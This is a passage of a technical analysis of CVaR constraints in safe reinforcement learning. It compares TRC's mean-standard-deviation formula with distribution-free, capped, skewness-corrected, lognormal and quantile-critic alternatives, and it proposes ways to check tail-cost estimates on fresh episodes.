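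With the repairs described earlier, Theorem 2 bounds CVaR itself, whatever the shape of the cost distribution, but the implemented update still omits the theorem's penalty.

The distribution-free version is more conservative than the normal formula. For policies whose cost return has a standard deviation equal to 80% of its mean, with α = 0.125 and a limit of 2.5, the normal formula allows a mean cost of up to 1.08, and the distribution-free version allows 0.80. If the cost return really is normal, a policy at the stricter limit has a CVaR of 1.86, so about a quarter of the limit goes unused. Kim and Oh did not test this coefficient, but it acts like a smaller α, which lowered reward on the point robot.

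### Repairing the gradient first

A larger coefficient also magnifies the error in TRC's surrogate for J_S. For the same one-state robot, with γ = 0.99 and a mean cost of 1, raising the probability of the risky action by 0.001 increases μ + hσ by 0.192 at α = 0.125, but the surrogates predict an increase of only 0.006. At α = 0.1, where h is 3, they predict a decrease.

The missing term depends on the cost already incurred, which the training data contains. If Pₜ is the discounted cost before time t, a surrogate with the right gradient is

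Ĵ_S(π′) = J_S(π) + E[Σ (π′(aₜ|sₜ)/π(aₜ|sₜ)) · (γ²ᵗA_S(sₜ, aₜ) + 2γᵗPₜA_C(sₜ, aₜ))]

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode collected by π. This needs no new network. It comes from expanding the square of the total, (Pₜ + γᵗZ)², where Z is the cost return from time t onwards. Every correction below that uses J_S needs the same repair.

### A cap for rare costs

For non-negative costs, CVaR can't exceed μ/α, so the estimate can be the smaller of μ/α and μ + hσ. A policy then passes if it meets either of two constraints:

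- its mean plus h(α) standard deviations is at most d/(1−γ), or
- its mean is at most αd/(1−γ).

The second constraint has the ordinary CPO form, with a limit of 0.3125 instead of 2.5 when α = 0.125. It requires no variance estimate, and its error bound does not contain 1/σ. The algorithm can solve the trust-region step once for each constraint and keep the solution with the higher predicted reward.

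The cap matters most when costs are rare and large. If a costly episode costs 100, α is 0.1 and the limit is 2.5, the uncapped distribution-free constraint allows such episodes with probability 0.00007, which is even stricter than the normal formula. With the cap, the allowed probability is 0.0025, exactly what the true CVaR allows. Keswani and colleagues extend the cap to a learned critic. If the critic's estimated mean is at most β and its root-mean-square quantile error is δ, the true CVaR is at most (β + δ)/α.

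The mean also gives a better recovery step than μ + kσ. In the earlier example, where one decision leads to a cost of 20 with probability 0.9, a recovery step on the mean lowers that probability, while a step on μ + kσ raises it, even with a larger k.

### Limiting the variance instead of the standard deviation

*Absolute Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) also bounds the mean and the spread together inside a trust region. Its method, APO, maximises the mean reward minus β times the variance, in order to raise a level that most episodes exceed. It has no separate cost constraint. APO guarantees that an episode's reward exceeds the mean minus β times the variance with probability at least 1 − 1/(1 + β²ψ), where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy has. This guarantee is weak when ψ is small. With β = 10 and ψ = 0.01, the guaranteed probability is only 50%.

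Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn the idea into a safety constraint by requiring the mean plus β times the variance to stay below a limit. They apply this constraint to the highest cost of any single step rather than to the cost return. To make this maximum fit the usual value functions, they add the highest cost so far to the state and count only its increases, which sum to the maximum. If hazard costs are 0 or 1, a robot that touches a hazard for one step therefore counts the same as one that stays inside for 500 steps.

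The variance form can be adapted to CVaR. For any β > 0, hσ is at most βσ² + h²/(4β), because the difference between the two sides is a square. The constraint

J_C + β(J_S − J_C²) ≤ d/(1−γ) − h²/(4β)

therefore guarantees the CVaR limit for every distribution, and its gradient has no 1/σ. It matches the constraint on μ + hσ only when σ = h/(2β) and is stricter otherwise. For α = 0.125 and σ = 0.8, the matching β is 1.65. If the engineer changes the units of cost, β has to change too.

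Both methods also depart from their theory in practice. Their variance bounds, unlike TRC's surrogate, include the change in the value function, but only through its worst-case size. The algorithms replace this size with a constant that the user tunes, and they average over states where the theory requires a maximum.

The bound for the constrained version also has a problem. Zhao and colleagues derive it for undiscounted costs by letting γ approach 1, but the printed error terms are proportional to H(1−H), where H is the episode length. These terms are negative for any episode longer than one step, so they can't bound the size of an error. A direct calculation gives positive terms of the same order. The theorem needs a correction before it supports the claimed high-probability guarantee.

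APO's results suggest that penalising variance need not lower average reward. It had a higher final average reward than TRPO, PPO and the older method A2C in 29 of 62 Atari games and 9 of 12 robot tasks. In the one game where Zhao and colleagues varied the coefficient, very small and very large values did worse. These tests measured the spread of rewards, so they can't show how constraining cost variance would affect reward.

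### Adding skewness

A distribution-free constraint must allow for shapes that may never occur. Learning something about the actual shape can make it less strict, and the simplest addition is a third moment. If T_C(s) is the expected cube of the cost return from state s, expanding (c + γZ′)³ gives

T_C(s) = E[c³ + 3γc²·V_C(s′) + 3γ²c·S_C(s′) + γ³·T_C(s′)]

For the three-state chain, this gives 0.573 at the start. Let J_T be the average of T_C over starting states. The skewness is then (J_T − 3J_C·J_S + 2J_C³)/σ³, which is 1.87 for the chain.

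The Cornish-Fisher expansion is a standard correction to normal quantiles. Its first-order version gives the skewness correction from earlier, which multiplies k(α) by 1 + q·skewness/6, with q = Φ⁻¹(1−α). At α = 0.1, this raises the chain's estimate from 1.23 to 1.62, and the true value is 1.71.

The expansion works only for moderate skewness. With terms for both skewness and kurtosis, the corrected quantiles stay in increasing order only if skewness is at most 6(√2 − 1), about 2.49, and kurtosis has a suitable value. A two-point cost with p = 0.1 has a skewness of 2.67, which is above this limit. The first-order version keeps the upper quantiles in order when skewness is positive, but it can be very inaccurate.

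The third moment is also harder to learn. TRC would need another critic and a surrogate that includes 3γ²ᵗPₜA_S and 3γᵗPₜ²A_C as well as the advantage for the cube. The correction divides the third central moment by σ², so it is even more sensitive than the standard deviation when costs are nearly constant. Theorems 1 and 2 don't cover the correction, and it guarantees nothing for cost distributions whose shape the first three moments don't describe.

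### Changing the family of distributions

Another option is to keep the two moments and assume a different distribution family. This helps only if the family's shape can change with the moments. If the shape is fixed, as with the Laplace or the logistic, only the coefficient on σ changes, so the result is the same as running TRC with another α.

Norton and colleagues found a related result for investment portfolios chosen to minimise the buffered probability of exceedance, the share of worst outcomes whose average equals a fixed loss threshold. The best portfolio is the same whether returns are normal, logistic, Laplace or Student-t. If the threshold is a cost limit, minimising this share means maximising (limit − μ)/σ for any of these distribution families.

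The lognormal, in contrast, changes shape as σ/μ changes. Its tail average is

CVaR_α(C) = (μ/α)·Φ(s − q), with s² = log(1 + σ²/μ²)

This expression never exceeds μ/α, so it satisfies the cap automatically. TRC could use it by replacing the weights on ∇J_C and ∇J_S with its derivatives. The table compares it with the other corrections for a two-point cost with L = 1 and α = 0.1.

| Probability of a costly episode | True CVaR | Normal formula | Capped distribution-free bound | Skewness correction | Lognormal |
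|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 | 1.63 |

The lognormal avoids large overestimates for rare costs but still gives 0.59 when the true value is 1. The skewness correction helps at p = 0.1 but is worse than no correction at p = 0.01. Capping the corrected estimate at μ/α would make the first two rows exact.

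### A separate probability of zero cost

The table suggests a more direct fix when many episodes have no cost, which is to learn the probability p that an episode has any cost at all. If p is at most α, the worst α share contains every costly episode, so the CVaR is exactly μ/α. If p is larger, only costly episodes are in the tail, and the normal formula can describe them alone:

CVaR_α(C) ≈ μ/p + k(α/p)·√(J_S/p − μ²/p²)

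This is exact in every row of the table. In the single-peaked worst case from earlier, where 85% of episodes have zero cost and the costs of the rest are spread evenly up to a maximum, it reduces the error at α = 0.1 from 33% to 1%. Replacing k(α/p) with h(α/p) gives a bound that holds for any non-negative cost and is much less strict than the capped bound when many episodes have zero cost. At p = 0.5 in the table, it gives 1.00 instead of 2.00.

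Estimating the probability of incurring any cost requires one more critic. Its target is 1 if the current step has a cost and otherwise its value at the next state, without discounting. Steps after the first cost don't affect this probability, so the surrogate leaves them out. The main obstacle is that TRC's soft cost is never exactly zero. An implementation would have to use the hard cost or treat very small soft costs as zero.

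Of these ways to add shape, changing the assumed family has been tested in at least one reinforcement learning experiment, which compared Weibull and normal versions of WCSAC. Because WCSAC uses a Lagrangian weight, the comparison gives little evidence about how much reward would be lost within a trust region. The third-moment and zero-probability versions follow from TRC's own recursions, but neither the TRC papers nor the quantile-based successor by Kim and colleagues tests them.

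### What a quantile critic changes

That successor, the safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC) of Kim and colleagues, learns quantiles but keeps TRC's mean-std constraint and the same kind of KL-limited update. If the critic outputs M quantiles θ₁, …, θ_M for a state and action, SDAC uses their average as the mean and the average of their squares as the second moment.

SDAC improves the moment estimates but doesn't correct the shape error. The estimated variance can't be negative when both moments come from the same quantiles and the same starting states. On four Safety Gym tasks with α = 0.25, SDAC met the constraint every time and averaged 1.78 times fewer violations than the second-best method. Its reward was in the middle or upper part of the range. Kim and colleagues attribute its advantage over off-policy TRC to the quantile critic, although SDAC also learns from different targets.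 In a separate test on the point robot, targets that relied more on observed costs reduced both violations and score.

They acknowledge that the mean-std measure is not coherent and may reduce uncertainty rather than risk. They suggest using a true CVaR constraint instead, with an auxiliary variable, the z in Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula. They warn that this variable can destabilise training, as earlier experiments with TRC's competitors indicated.

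Averaging the critic's tail estimate over starting states would give the wrong CVaR, as the example with easy and hard layouts showed. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) uses this average as its CVaR and constrains it with a barrier term that grows as the policy approaches the limit. Its variance measure also leaves out differences in mean cost between starting states.

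### A trust-region step on the tail itself

A quantile critic can still be used to constrain the CVaR of the whole cost return, C, in a trust-region update. The algorithm would pool the critic's quantiles over all starting states and set z to the level that a share α of them exceed. If z is held fixed during the update, the minimisation formula becomes an ordinary expectation of max(C − z, 0).

To assign this excess to individual steps, the algorithm tracks how much cost remains before the episode crosses z. At time t, this allowance is yₜ = (z − Pₜ)/γᵗ. The critic's expected excess after action a is the average of max(θᵢ(s, a) − yₜ, 0) over its quantiles. Subtracting the average over the policy's actions gives an excess advantage A_X, and the surrogate is

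z + (1/α)·(E[max(C − z, 0)] + E[Σ γᵗ·(π′(aₜ|sₜ)/π(aₜ|sₜ))·A_X(sₜ, aₜ, yₜ)])

CVaR is the minimum over z, so any fixed z gives an upper bound if the expectations are exact. CPO's error bound also applies once the allowance is part of the state, with a penalty divided by α. The policy doesn't need to observe the allowance. This construction removes the normal assumption and keeps the trust-region step, but SDAC does not use it. How stable the construction is and how much it reduces reward are unknown.

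It also requires an accurate critic. Keswani and colleagues prove that the CVaR error is at most δ/√α, where δ is again the root-mean-square error of the quantiles. At α = 0.125, this bound guarantees a CVaR error below a tenth of TRC's limit of 2.5 only if δ is below 0.09.

Their own algorithm adjusts its Lagrangian weight using the measured CVaR of recent episodes rather than the critic's estimate, so errors in the critic don't distort the measured violation. TRC could adopt this simpler idea by using the measured tail to set the violation v and the formula only to compute the gradient b. The formula's error would then affect the direction of the step but not the decision about whether the current policy is safe.

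### Bias against noise

Measured tails are noisy, which was Kim and Oh's explanation for the poor results of the sampling methods. How much noise does the normal formula actually remove? For N independent normal cost returns, its approximate standard error, with the mean and standard deviation taken from the same sample, is

σ·√(1 + k²/2)/√N

At α = 0.1, the standard error of the normal-approximation estimate is 1.59σ/√N and that of the sample tail average is 1.93σ/√N, so the sample average needs about 46% more episodes for the same precision. At α = 0.01, the errors are 2.13σ/√N and 4.59σ/√N, and the sample average needs 4.6 times as many episodes. Hou and colleagues similarly note that gradients from sampled tails can become noisier in proportion to 1/α.

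This comparison favours the formula because it assumes that the formula is correct. For exponential costs at α = 0.1, the standard errors rise to 3.27σ/√N for the formula and 4.36σ/√N for the sample average, but the formula is 0.55σ too low on average. Beyond about 28 episodes, the sample average has the smaller mean squared error. When costly episodes are rare, both methods depend on the same few observations, so their standard errors can be nearly equal. For a two-point cost with p = 0.01, they are 9.6σ/√N for the formula and 10σ/√N for the sample average.

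At TRC's tail mass, then, the formula has a modest statistical advantage. Its larger advantages are that it is differentiable and can use critics, which retain information from earlier batches and predict the effect of actions before the new policy runs. Neither of these matters when the policy is fixed and the engineer only wants to estimate its tail cost.

### Checking on fresh episodes

An engineer can test the formula by freezing the policy and running it on new random layouts, with the same action randomness as in training. Training episodes are less suitable because the algorithm has already used them to choose the policy, and so may have favoured policies whose estimates happened to be low. The check needs three numbers, all for the same discounted cost that the constraint uses:

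1. the tail cost that the algorithm estimated during training,
2. the normal formula with the mean and standard deviation of the fresh episodes, and
3. the average of the worst α share of the fresh episodes.

Apart from sampling noise, the gap between the first two numbers comes from errors in the learned moments. The gap between the second and third comes from the shape of the distribution. Repeating the calculation with undiscounted hazard steps shows whether the policy is also safe by the measure that matters in deployment.

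The second and third numbers come from the same episodes, so much of their noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If costs are normal and α = 0.1, the difference has a standard error of about 1.08σ/√N. With 100 episodes, a difference of more than 0.22σ is evidence against a normal distribution. For other cost distributions, the engineer can estimate the margin of error by resampling whole episodes with replacement and recomputing the difference many times.

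The fresh sample also gives an empirical coefficient, (tail average − mean)/standard deviation, which can replace k(α) if training continues. This coefficient stays correct only while the shape of the cost distribution stays the same, so the check has to be repeated as the policy changes. Running 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each uses as much data as 100 updates of off-policy TRC, so the check is practical at intervals but not after every update.

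Rare costs require many more episodes. If 100 fresh episodes all have zero cost, all three numbers may be zero, but the true probability of a costly episode could be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. With costs of up to 100, α = 0.1 and a limit of 2.5, the engineer would need about 1,200 episodes without any cost to conclude that the CVaR is within the limit.
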